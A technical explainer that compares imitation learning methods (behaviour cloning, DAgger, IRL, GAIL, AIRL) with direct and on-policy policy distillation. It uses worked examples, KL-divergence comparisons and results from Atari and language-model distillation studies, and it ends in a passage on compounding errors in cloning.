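# Imitating an expert whose action probabilities are unavailable: inverse reinforcement learning and GAIL compared with direct policy distillation

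## What a learner can observe of an expert

Imitation learning trains a program, called the learner, to act as another agent, called the expert, does. The expert may be a human driver, a conventional program or a large neural network. Engineers use imitation when they can show good behaviour more easily than they can score it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of ALVINN, a 1988 self-driving system that learned by mimicking human drivers, because good driving is hard to write down as a formula.

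Direct policy distillation trains the learner to reproduce the expert's action probabilities. Behaviour cloning trains it to predict the expert's recorded actions. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward, a numerical score that would explain the expert's behaviour, and then trains the learner to maximise it. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a second model, the discriminator, to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's, and trains the learner to make the two harder to distinguish.

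The choice among these methods depends on what the learner can observe of the expert. One can read every number computed by a network on one's own computer, but observe only one steering angle at a time from a human driver. Even if hidden probabilities rule out distillation, it does not follow that the learner needs IRL or GAIL, as the basic definitions show.

### Decisions in sequence

The standard model is the Markov decision process. For example, suppose a robot starts in the middle of a corridor of five cells with a battery charger at each end. The robot's cell is the *state*, and the robot has three *actions*: left, stay and right. Its wheels slip one time in ten, leaving it where it was, so the state and action determine only the probability of each next state. The robot earns a *reward* of 1 for each decision it makes on a charger and 0 for every other decision. The number of decisions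 in an episode is the *horizon*, H, which is 4 in this example.

A *policy* $\pi$ gives a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ to every action $a$ in every state $s$. One run of the policy produces a *trajectory*, $(s_1, a_1, \dots, s_H, a_H)$, and the sum of the rewards along it is the *return*. A robot that moves left twice without slipping, and then stays put, makes its third and fourth decisions on a charger and has a return of 2. Averaged over all the chance involved, the policy's expected return is

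$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, a_h)\Big].$$

The expert in the corridor, $\pi_E$, moves left with probability 0.495, right with probability 0.495, and stays put with probability 0.01 when it is in the middle cell. Anywhere else, it heads for the nearer charger and waits there. The learner never sees the rewards, but it should make $J(\pi_E) - J(\pi)$ small. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) calls this difference the imitation gap. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) stresses that the expert can be any policy, not just an optimal one, and the learner aims only to do as well as the expert.

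Text generation fits the same scheme. In Sun and van der Schaar's worked example, the state is "The color of the sky" and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), "is". The next state is "The color of the sky is", and the next action is "blue". The transition rule is deterministic and known in advance, because the environment only appends the token. The reward is missing, because nothing in the text scores the answer. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2026) instead treats a whole response as one action, which makes the horizon 1.

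This simple description holds only when the model does nothing but write text. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) points out that once the model calls tools, the state also includes what the tools return, and the model's actions change the environment in which it makes later decisions.

### From full probabilities to silent recordings

The most open expert returns its whole action distribution at any state. For the middle cell, the corridor expert would return 0.495, 0.01, 0.495. In *Policy Distillation*, Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) had this kind of access to networks that played ten Atari games. Each network was a *teacher*, an expert that is itself a neural network and can answer queries. For every screen, it estimated the future score that each possible action would bring and picked the action with the highest value,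 so it had no ready-made probabilities to copy. The researchers stored the values for all actions, passed them through a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into probabilities, and chose how sharp to make the resulting distribution.

A more limited form of feedback gives the learner only the expert's probability for one chosen action. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes such a set-up for language models. The learner writes an answer, and the teacher returns the log probability it would have given to each token the learner picked. The teacher can score the whole answer in one pass. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) calls this "action feedback" and uses "full feedback" for the richer kind. In the corridor, a learner that stays in the middle cell and asks about that action receives 0.01, which shows that staying was a mistake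 but not where to go. It could find out by asking about the other two actions, but asking about every token in a language model's vocabulary at every position would be impractical.

Commercial interfaces can fall between these two levels. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, July 2025) announced that Google's interface to its Gemini models would show the probabilities of the token Gemini chose and its top alternatives. Such access can also disappear. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's developer forum, the user J_Kvt reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no probabilities, although the older 2.5 Flash still did.

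Many experts have no action probabilities that a learner can read, but they can say what they would do in a given state. The learner can then request a sampled action by presenting a state $s$ and receiving one draw $a \sim \pi_E(\cdot \mid s)$. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, used a human player this way in the racing game Super Tux Kart. The learner drove, and the human supplied the steering for the states it reached. Their method, DAgger, adds these corrections to the training data and retrains the learner. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) studies the same protocol with an expert whose answers are noisy.

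A learner could estimate a patient expert's distribution from samples alone. A hundred requests in the middle cell would return about fifty lefts and fifty rights, but few people will label the same moment of a race a hundred times. Still, one sampled action can be more useful than one probability, because the sample identifies an action the expert actually takes. The two levels are therefore only loosely ordered.

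A learner with a fixed set of demonstrations cannot query the expert. It has only recorded trajectories of states and actions, which cover only the states the expert visited. Robotics has many such datasets. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes robomimic, a study of learning from offline human demonstrations that compares six algorithms on five simulated and three real manipulation tasks. For language models, the equivalent is a file of finished answers. Thinking Machines Lab began its mathematics experiments with OpenThoughts-3, a dataset of reasoning problems and the responses that another model, QwQ-32B, wrote to them.

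The least informative records show states without actions. Gameplay videos, for example, show the screen but not the buttons the player pressed. If a video of the corridor shows the robot in cells 3, 3, 2, 1, a viewer cannot tell whether the robot first chose to stay or tried to move and slipped. This problem hardly arises in plain text, because each new state includes the token that produced it.

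### Whether the learner can try things out

Access to the environment is separate from access to the expert. It lets the learner act and see which states follow, but not see rewards. Swamy and colleagues sort imitation methods into three classes by what the learner tries to match (per-step rewards or longer-run action values). For each class, they list separately whether the method must run the learner in the environment and whether it must query the expert. One kind of access can be available without the other. For example, a robotics group may have a good simulator but only old recordings from an operator who has left, while a hospital may have an expert on call but no acceptable way to let an untrained policy act.

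Trying out actions is much harder in some settings than in others. A model that only writes text needs just the compute to generate it. For a machine in the physical world, trials can be impractical, and *DexDICE* (2026) gives this as the reason for offline imitation, which learns only from stored data and often supplements scarce expert recordings with others of uncertain quality. Even in simulation, a learner may need a lot of interaction with the environment. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) reports that GAIL needed about as much interaction as it had taken to train the experts from the true reward.

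Environment access also makes *on-policy* training possible, meaning training on states or responses that the current learner produces. Song and Zheng use the term strictly and count answers from an earlier version of the learner as off-policy. A teacher can score these old answers again, but their states are still the ones the earlier learner reached.

### Measuring how close two policies are

A policy affects both what the learner does in a state and how often it gets there. *State-action occupancy* captures the two together. For a fixed horizon, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, define it at each step as

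$$d_h^{\pi}(s,a) = \Pr(s_h = s,\ a_h = a \mid \pi).$$

Ho and Ermon, who let episodes run on without end, add up all steps and shrink later ones by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1:

$$\rho_{\pi}(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\Pr(s_t = s \mid \pi).$$

Dividing the occupancy of a state-action pair by the total occupancy of its state recovers the policy, $\pi(a \mid s) = \rho_\pi(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\rho_\pi(s,a')$, wherever that total is positive. A learner that matches the expert's occupancy exactly therefore behaves as the expert does in every state the expert visits.

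To compare action probabilities within one state, most of the literature uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they separate. It is not symmetric:

$$\text{forward:}\quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_E, \pi) = \sum_a \pi_E(a \mid s)\log\frac{\pi_E(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

$$\text{reverse:}\quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_E) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_E(a \mid s)}$$

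Forward KL penalises a learner for missing actions the expert takes, while reverse KL penalises it for taking actions the expert would not. Suppose that in the middle cell one learner hedges, giving each of the three actions a probability of one third, and another commits to going left, with probability 0.98 for left and 0.01 for each of the others. Using natural logarithms, forward KL is lower for the hedging learner (0.36, against 1.59 for the committed one), and reverse KL is lower for the committed learner (0.63, against 0.91 for the hedging one).

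If both learners copy the expert perfectly in the other cells, the committed learner also has the expert's expected return, because it sets off for a charger with probability 0.99, like the expert, and both ends give the same reward. But its occupancy is quite different. At the second decision, it is in the cell to the left with probability 0.88, compared with 0.45 for the expert. Matching the expert's return can thus be easier than matching its behaviour, a difference that Viano and colleagues exploit.

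The two directions of KL divergence favor different policies here because neither learner can match the expert exactly. An expert $\pi_E$ is *realizable* when $\pi_E \in \Pi$, where $\Pi$ is the set of policies that the learner's model can express. Otherwise the learner is *misspecified*, as a small network often is when it copies a large one. If the expert is realizable, both divergences reach zero at the same policy, and the choice between them matters little with enough data. If the learner is misspecified, the choice determines which of the expert's behaviors it reproduces.

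### What each method asks for

The formulas also show what becomes impossible when probabilities are hidden. Forward KL splits into two averages over the expert's actions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_E,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_E}[\log \pi_E(a \mid s)] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_E}[\log \pi(a \mid s)].$$

The first term of the forward KL does not depend on the learner, so training can ignore it. The second can be estimated from recordings of the expert's actions. Maximising the probability that the learner assigns to those actions therefore minimises forward KL on the expert's states, up to sampling error. This method is behaviour cloning, usually called supervised fine-tuning when applied to language models, and it does not require the expert's action probabilities. A single recorded action gives a noisier training signal than the full set of probabilities, but the expected objective is the same. Reverse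 KL cannot be minimised this way because it requires $\pi_E(a \mid s)$ for actions that the learner picked.

The table lists the requirements of the main methods, including adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduced AIRL to recover a usable reward and a policy at the same time.

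| Method | From the expert | From the environment | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct distillation on stored states | Full action distribution at each state | Nothing further | Policy |
| On-policy distillation | At least the probability of each action the learner picks | Runs of the learner | Policy |
| Behaviour cloning | Demonstrations with actions | Nothing | Policy |
| DAgger | An action on request in states the learner reaches | Runs of the learner | Policy |
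| IRL | Demonstrations | Runs of the learner, or a known transition rule | Reward, then a policy trained on it |
| AIRL | Demonstrations | Runs of the learner | Reward and policy |
| GAIL | Demonstrations | Many runs of the learner | Policy |

GAIL's discriminator acts as a reward during training but is a poor reward to keep afterwards. Fu and colleagues note that at the optimum it outputs 0.5 for every state and action, so its output no longer distinguishes better behavior from worse.

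A comparison of distillation with IRL and GAIL should include at least one more approach, behaviour cloning, which is the easiest to overlook. Sun and van der Schaar list it as a solver in four of their seven problem settings, including the one they label inverse RL. Cloning and GAIL can start from the same demonstrations, but GAIL also requires running the learner many times, so the case for using it over cloning depends on what those runs add.

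## Direct distillation from a teacher whose probabilities can be read

Direct distillation requires more from the expert than any other method in the table above because it needs the expert's action probabilities, so the expert is almost always a neural network. Distillation also provides a baseline for measuring how much a learner loses when it cannot read those probabilities.

The procedure has four steps:

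1. Choose which policy generates the states: the teacher, the current learner or some other source.
2. Run the teacher on those states and read its probability for every action, or for as many actions as its interface returns.
3. Choose a loss that measures the gap between the teacher's distribution and the learner's, usually forward or reverse KL.
4. Adjust the learner's parameters to reduce the loss. If the learner generates the states, return to step 1, because an updated learner reaches different ones.

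If $\mu$ is the policy that generates the states, $d^{\mu}$ the frequency with which it visits them, $D$ the measure of disagreement and $\theta$ the learner's parameters, the aim is to minimise

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\mu}}\big[D\big(\pi_E(\cdot \mid s),\ \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\big)\big].$$

Most variants of distillation differ in their choice of $\mu$ and $D$.

### Atari and the three losses

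Distillation began as a way to compress classifiers, and Rusu and colleagues applied it to networks that play Atari games. Each teacher was a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the future score from each action, called the action's Q-value. The teacher generated all the states, making 5% of its moves at random for variety. A buffer kept the last ten hours of play, and after every new hour the learner took 10,000 update steps on batches drawn from the buffer.

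The researchers compared three losses. One trained the learner to predict the teacher's best action, by minimising $-\log \pi_\theta(a_{\text{best}} \mid s)$. Another trained it to reproduce the Q-values themselves, by minimising the squared error. The last turned the Q-values into probabilities and minimised forward KL:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(q^{T}/\tau),\ \mathrm{softmax}(q^{S})\big),$$

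where $q^T$ holds the teacher's Q-values, $q^S$ the learner's outputs, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how sharp the target is.

When the teacher is a classifier, engineers usually raise the temperature, because a trained classifier puts nearly all its probability on one class and a softer distribution makes the second and third most likely classes visible. Q-values need a lower temperature. At 15 decisions a second, a single move rarely changes the final score by much, so the values of good and bad moves are close together. If three moves have values of 2.00, 1.98 and 1.95, the softmax at a temperature of 1 gives 0.34, 0.33 and 0.32, and a learner that copied these probabilities would play almost at random. At 0.01, it gives 0.88, 0.12 and less than 0.01. Rusu and colleagues tried four temperatures from 1 down to 0.001 and chose 0.01.

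Close Q-values are also a problem for squared error. An error of 0.03 in a Q-value barely changes the loss, but it can swap the best move with the second best. Each entry in the table is the learner's score as a percentage of its teacher's, for learners the same size as the teacher.

| Game | Squared error | Best action only | KL, temperature 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 33.9 | 77.6 | 94.7 |
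| Freeway | 99.4 | 101.4 | 103.5 |
| Pong | 94.4 | 94.9 | 100.9 |
| Q*bert | 122.2 | 147.6 | 155.0 |

Much smaller learners also did well with the KL loss. Over ten games, a network with a quarter of the teacher's 1.7 million parameters averaged 108% of the teacher's score, one with 7% of the parameters averaged 102%, and one with 4% averaged 84%. A single network four times the size of one teacher learned all ten games and averaged 89% of the teachers' scores, but it scored only 32% in Space Invaders.

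In another test, one network learned three games at once. It averaged 117% of its teachers' scores when trained with the KL loss and 105% when trained on best-action labels, while a DQN trained directly on the three games reached 84%. The best-action labels included no probabilities, and recordings of the teachers' play would have contained nearly the same labels, since the teachers played their best action except for the random moves. Training on the teachers' full list of values added 12 points here and 17 in Breakout, but the learner could outscore its teachers without it.

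### Who generates the states

Rusu and colleagues took every state from the teacher's play. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues, 2019) compared this with other sources of states in 1,000 randomly generated grid worlds. They trained a teacher in each world and distilled it on states reached by the teacher, by the learner, or by a policy that chose moves uniformly at random. When trained on the states it reached itself, the learner matched the teacher's performance in about a third of the steps it needed with the teacher's states and a tenth of the steps it needed with the random policy's states.

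The reason is that a nearly deterministic teacher visits only a narrow range of states, so a learner that leaves that range has had no training on the states it reaches. The advantage was smaller with more random teachers. Training on the teacher's states gave better results on only one measure, agreement with the teacher along the teacher's own trajectories, which matters little once the learner acts for itself.

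In larger environments the benefit looks more modest. Spigler (2024), in *Proximal Policy Distillation*, distilled teachers for 11 Atari games, four simulated robots and four games from Procgen, a suite that tests agents on levels they have not seen. For learners about a quarter of the teacher's size, training on the learner's states instead of the teacher's raised the learner's score from 86% to 94% of the teacher's score on Atari and from 72% to 78% on Procgen. On the robots, learners reached 99% with either set of states. These are final scores, whereas the threefold reduction in the grid worlds was in training time.

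The variety of the states used for distillation may matter as much as their source. In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) proved a bound on performance in environments absent from training. The bound requires strict symmetry assumptions, and it improves when the distillation states are more diverse and when the policy averages several distilled learners. Their experiments supported using both diverse states and averaging in settings where the assumptions fail.

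When the learner trains on the states it visits, each update reduces its disagreement with the teacher at those states but does not account for how the new policy will change which states it visits. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that such updates are in general not the gradient of any loss. They still converge to the teacher's policy if the learner stores a separate distribution for each state, but they can cycle forever when combined with rewards from the environment. The updates become a true gradient if the learner also receives a penalty equal to its disagreement with the teacher at the next state, which discourages it from moving to states where it copies the teacher badly.

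Changing the states used for distillation does not improve the teacher itself. When Czarnecki and colleagues replaced the teacher's best action with another in a quarter of the states, learners that copied faithfully levelled off at 2 to 4 points. A learner that copied only where the teacher's expected return exceeded its own reached about 7, the score of the intact teacher. Spigler added noise to the teachers' parameters, which cut their Atari scores to 0.34 of the original. Distillation on the learner's states brought the learner to 0.46, and adding the game's own reward brought it to 0.64. Selective copying and the added reward both depend on rewards or estimates of future reward, which an imitation learner normally lacks.

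### What the direction of the KL changes

Suppose a car is heading for a fallen tree on a wide track. The teacher swerves left with probability 0.49, swerves right with probability 0.49 and drives straight with probability 0.02. Neither of two candidate learners can copy these probabilities exactly.

| | Left | Straight on | Right | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
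| Hedging learner | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.303 | 0.639 |
| Committed learner | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.238 | 0.582 |

Forward KL weights each action by the teacher's probability. The teacher swerves right about half the time but the committed learner almost never does, and this difference contributes $0.49 \ln(0.49/0.02) = 1.567$. The learner's extra probability on swerving left offsets 0.330 of that. Reverse KL weights each action by the learner's probability. The hedging learner's largest term comes from driving straight and equals $0.32 \ln(0.32/0.02) = 0.887$. The two swerves together offset 0.249 of that.

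The car that hits the tree 16 times as often as the teacher is therefore the better copy by forward KL. This can easily happen when the learner cannot represent the teacher's policy. Song and Zheng illustrate it with a teacher whose distribution has two separate peaks and a learner that can express only a single bell curve. The forward-KL fit spreads over both peaks and puts more probability between them, while the reverse-KL fit concentrates near one peak. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* notes that forward KL can lead a language model that is too small to fit its teacher to generate text to which the teacher assigns low probability.

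Reverse KL does not measure safety either. If the hedging learner drove straight with probability 0.28 and split the rest evenly, its reverse KL would fall to 0.517, lower than the committed learner's, but it would still hit the tree more than a quarter of the time. Both divergences measure disagreement with the teacher's probabilities, and neither accounts for how bad a collision is.

Czarnecki and colleagues point out a related problem with methods that minimise the reverse cross-entropy, $-\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\log \pi_E(a \mid s)$, which is reverse KL without the term that rewards the learner for higher entropy. The best policy under this loss always takes the teacher's most probable action. If a teacher went left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4, the learner would always go left. With the full reverse KL, a learner that can represent the teacher's policy still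 ends up at 0.6 and 0.4.

### A teacher that scores the learner's own text

On-policy distillation applies the same ideas to language models, with the teacher scoring each token that the learner writes. In the version that Thinking Machines Lab describes, the token $y_t$, written after the prefix $c_t$ (the prompt and everything the learner has written so far), earns the score

$$r_t = \log \pi_E(y_t \mid c_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid c_t).$$

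A standard reinforcement learning update then makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. The average of $r_t$ over the learner's choices at a prefix equals minus the reverse KL, so one teacher probability per token is enough to train on.

In the lab's example, the learner treated a puzzle about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher gave low probabilities to tokens at the start of phrases that led to the error. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the text before it.

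Thinking Machines Lab started with Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on 400,000 prompts with recorded answers and scored 60% on AIME'24, a mathematics benchmark. On-policy distillation raised the score to 70% in about 150 steps. Extrapolating from smaller runs, the lab estimated that continuing with recorded answers would have taken about two million prompts to reach the same score. By this estimate, distillation used a ninth of the computation if the recorded answers already existed, and about a thirtieth if the teacher had to generate them. The lab calls its extrapolation optimistic about training on recorded answers.

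The comparison with reinforcement learning comes from runs carried out by the Qwen team, which the lab cites. From a starting score of 55.0% on the same benchmark, reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, and on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800. This reduction in compute depends on having a teacher that already has the skill. In a further test, the lab trained such a teacher with reinforcement learning, then distilled it back into the original model. The distillation took 7 to 10 times fewer update steps than the reinforcement learning had.

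On-policy distillation can also restore abilities that later training has damaged. After the lab trained Qwen3-8B on a mix of company documents and chat data, its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. Distillation with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher raised that score to 83% and the score on questions about the documents from 36% to 41%.

A weakness of the one-number signal is that the committed learner in the car example must swerve right to find out that it should do so more often. It swerves left in 96% of its attempts and receives a score of −0.67 each time. It swerves right, and receives +3.20, in only 2% of attempts, so there is a 36% chance that it never does so in 50 attempts. Song and Zheng explain that a negative score on one action raises the probabilities of the others in proportion to their current values, so each left swerve pushes the learner equally towards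 the right and towards the tree.

*Mismatch Matters* (2026) finds the same asymmetry in language models: the tokens a learner neglects carry valuable information from the teacher but seldom appear in the learner's text. In *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that most sampled tokens received negative scores, so a few positive ones, including common filler words, dominated training.

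The alternative is to compare the teacher's and student's probabilities across the whole vocabulary at every position. DeepSeek does this for its V4 models. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) attributes this choice to the noise and instability that single-token estimates can cause in training. With a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, storing all the teachers' scores was impractical for DeepSeek, even on disk. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes storing the output of each teacher's last internal layer instead and recomputing the full-vocabulary scores from it as needed during training.

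Using full distributions removes the noise from sampling one token, but the score $r_t$ still does not account for how a token changes the prefixes that follow. Crediting each token with all later scores as well gives the exact gradient for whole answers but adds far more noise. For answers of length $T$, Fu and colleagues derive worst-case variance bounds that grow as $T^4$ for the exact version and $T^2$ for the token-by-token version. Thinking Machines Lab tried counting later scores, saw no improvement and left them out.

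### Full distributions, sampled labels and mixtures

A full distribution from the teacher is called a soft label, and a single token sampled from it is a hard label. With forward KL, the expected objective is the same for both, as the first section showed, so soft labels should give a similar result with less noise. Experiments with language models do not fully match this prediction.

Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, trained learners on text written by the teacher, using each kind of label alone and in mixtures. The table gives average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks.

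| Labels | Llama, 8B teacher, 1B learner | Qwen2.5, 7B teacher, 3B learner |
|---|---|---|
| None (no distillation) | 14.40 | 44.39 |
| Hard | 16.42 | 52.45 |
| Soft | 23.25 | 51.87 |
| Fixed mixture | 24.23 | 53.56 |
| Best adaptive method | 26.27 | 55.16 |

Soft labels were much better than hard labels for the small Llama learner and slightly worse for the Qwen learner. Mixtures of the two beat either alone for both learners. Adding hard labels made the learner match the teacher less closely on the teacher's own text, but it reduced *exposure bias*, the additional error a learner makes when it continues its own text instead of the teacher's. Mixtures did better overall because this reduction was larger than the loss of fit.

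Wang and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing two kinds of position in a text. At a "bridge", the next token must be exact, because writing a minus for a plus, for example, ruins a derivation. In a "garden", several tokens are acceptable, such as "great" or "excellent". Hard labels produce sharper distributions, which help the learner avoid wrong tokens at bridges, while soft labels preserve the teacher's variety in gardens. One of their adaptive methods therefore gives the soft label less weight wherever the teacher is confident. Reversing this rule hurt performance, which supports the explanation.

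In Wang and colleagues' Qwen test, the mixture also achieved 1.43% higher average accuracy than on-policy distillation and used 9.7 times less compute per training step. This is consistent with Thinking Machines Lab's figures because the two comparisons measure different things. Wang and colleagues compare the compute per step, which is high when the learner must generate its own text, while the lab compares the total compute needed to reach a given score from an already well-trained start. Adding hard labels to on-policy training also gave better results than using soft labels alone.

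The length of the teacher's answer matters too. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (Ghita, Desai and Boier, 2026) distilled a 32-billion-parameter model into versions pruned to half its size, to sort financial headlines into 35 types of event. Training on the teacher's full distributions over both its written reasoning and its final label produced the most accurate learners at every amount of data. Training on full distributions over the label alone, which is only one to three tokens long, gave erratic results and eroded the learner's general knowledge.

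Plain hard labels had one advantage in this study. Learners that trained on them through small add-on weights assigned better probabilities to the correct classes but classified less accurately. The runs also differed in which weights they trained, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

### Different tokenizers and shortened lists

Comparing probabilities token by token requires the teacher and student to split text into tokens in the same way. *What Broke & Why* (2026) treats a shared tokenizer as a strict requirement. Even models that share a tokenizer may format conversations differently, and the loss then compares positions that do not correspond, without raising an error.

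In experiments by Fu and colleagues, the learner and teacher split the marker that opens a passage of reasoning at different points, so the teacher gave the learner's first piece a low probability even though both models would have written the same marker. Training a 7-billion-parameter learner with single-token scores raised its average on five mathematics benchmarks from 28.2 to 36.4. Leaving the problematic special tokens out of the loss raised the average to 40.7, so the formatting mismatch had removed more than a third of the total gain.

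The paper's main proposed method compares the two models' probabilities for the teacher's $K$ most probable tokens at each position. It first rescales each set of probabilities to add up to 1, because training could otherwise become unstable. The method scored 41.7 without special treatment of the troublesome tokens, while the teacher scored 56.0. It is a useful compromise when full distributions require too much computation or memory, or when an interface returns only the top few probabilities.

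But rescaling can hide a serious error. In the car example, the teacher's top two actions are left and right, at 0.49 each, and the hedging learner gives them 0.34 each. Both pairs rescale to 0.5 and 0.5, so the loss is zero and the learner continues to hit the tree about a third of the time. Song and Zheng describe two repairs. One pools all the omitted tokens into a single extra category, which would recover the full reverse KL of 0.639 here. The other adds a sampled correction when the learner picks a token outside the list, and gives the right gradient on average.

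### When the learner's text is unfamiliar to the teacher

On-policy training lets the learner practice with its own mistakes, but it also relies on the teacher's probabilities for text the teacher would not have written. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Students Where They Are*, measured the effect by having teachers finish answers that learners had begun. One teacher, Qwen3-4B, solved 61.0% of problems on five mathematics benchmarks when it started from scratch. It solved 28.9% when it continued from the first half of a learner's answer, and 22.4% when it continued from the first 90%.

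Some of this decline would occur no matter who wrote the opening, because a bad opening is hard to recover from and a long one leaves less room for the rest of the answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the teacher on its own openings. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) narrows down the cause by showing that the teacher's accuracy falls markedly with longer openings when the learner's answer is heading for a wrong result. *O$^2$PD* (2026) finds that learners, by contrast, do better the more of the answer the teacher has already written.

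After a wrong step, the teacher's probabilities can be split between two kinds of continuation. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) describes the distribution as a mixture, with one peak that continues the error for consistency and another that returns to the correct solution. Repetition is a worse problem. Fu and colleagues found that when a learner falls into a loop, the teacher also gives the repeated words high probability, since the preceding text makes them likely. The KL is then low, and the learner receives hardly any correction. Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means behaviour that is probable under the teacher, but in a loop that behaviour includes more repetition.

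Song and Zheng report that the teacher's confidence did not consistently predict reliability in tests on mathematics and code. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* instead relies on the outcome, distilling the whole answer when the learner succeeds and only the opening when it fails.

Zhang and colleagues retrain the teacher before distillation, rewarding it for reaching the correct result from learners' unfinished answers. The teacher's accuracy when continuing from the halfway point rose from 28.9% to 49.9%, so a correct result was still reachable from many of those answers. The learner distilled from this teacher averaged 35.3%, compared with 31.5% from the original teacher and 12.5% with no distillation. With another pair of models, ordinary distillation raised the learner's score by only 0.6 points, while distillation from the retrained teacher raised it by 3.7. Both remedies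 require a way to check answers, which the teacher's probabilities do not provide.

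## Copying recorded actions: behaviour cloning and asking the expert for corrections

When the expert's probabilities are hidden, the simplest remaining method is behaviour cloning. Given $n$ recorded trajectories, it chooses the policy with the lowest *log loss*:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi}\ \Big[-\sum_{i,h}\log \pi(a_{i,h} \mid s_{i,h})\Big].$$

Here $s_{i,h}$ and $a_{i,h}$ are the state and action at step $h$ of trajectory $i$, and the sum covers every recorded step. The loss for a recorded action is 0.105 if the learner gives it a probability of 0.9, and 2.303 if the learner gives it 0.1. Training does not require a model of the environment, because a trajectory's probability is the product of its action probabilities and transition probabilities, and only the action probabilities depend on the policy. The policy that makes the recorded actions most probable therefore also makes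 the recorded trajectories most probable.

### What hidden probabilities cost

Suppose the learner is a network that produces a score for each action and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. For one recorded action $a$, the gradient of the log loss with respect to the scores is $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s) - e_a$, where $e_a$ is a list with a 1 for action $a$ and 0 for every other action. Cross-entropy against the expert's full distribution has the gradient $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s) - \pi_E(\cdot \mid s)$. The average of $e_a$ over the expert's choices is $\pi_E$, so

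$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_E}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s) - e_a\big] = \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s) - \pi_E(\cdot \mid s).$$

In the middle cell of the corridor, the expert goes left, stays and goes right with probabilities 0.495, 0.01 and 0.495. If the learner starts at one third for each, training on the full distribution gives the gradient (−0.162, 0.323, −0.162). A training step moves against the gradient, so it raises the scores for left and right. A recording of the expert going left gives (−0.667, 0.333, 0.333), so the step wrongly lowers the score for right. A recording of the expert going right wrongly lowers the score for left, and the errors cancel on average.

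This extra noise arises because the expert's probabilities are hidden. If the expert takes an action with probability 0.7, the action's frequency in $n$ recordings of the same state has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/n}$. Reducing that to 0.01 takes 2,100 recordings, while a single query to a teacher whose probabilities can be read returns 0.7 exactly. An action with probability 0.99 needs only 99 recordings for the same standard error. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, one recording shows its whole distribution there.

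Few states appear more than once in a real dataset, so the network has to pool evidence from similar states. It can do this well where there are many recordings, but badly where there are none. Access to the expert's action probabilities would not fill that gap if they were also recorded only in states the expert visited.

### How small errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the loss from cloning can grow with the square of the horizon. Suppose that the expert is deterministic, each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the learner disagrees with the expert in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the states on the expert's trajectories. The argument has three steps:

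1. Until its first disagreement, the learner sees exactly the states the expert would have seen. The chance that it has disagreed at least once by any given step is therefore at most $H\varepsilon$.
2. After a disagreement, the learner may be in states unlike any in the recordings. In the worst case, it earns nothing from then on.
3. The expected loss at each step is then at most $H\varepsilon$, and there are $H$ steps, so

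$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) \le H^2\varepsilon.$$

For example, a learner might have a 1% chance of error at each of 100 steps and earn a reward of 1 for every step on course. If it cannot undo a mistake, it collects $\sum_{h=1}^{100} 0.99^h \approx 63$ on average and loses about 37. If it can return to the expert's path immediately, each mistake forfeits the reward for one step, and it loses about 1 in total.

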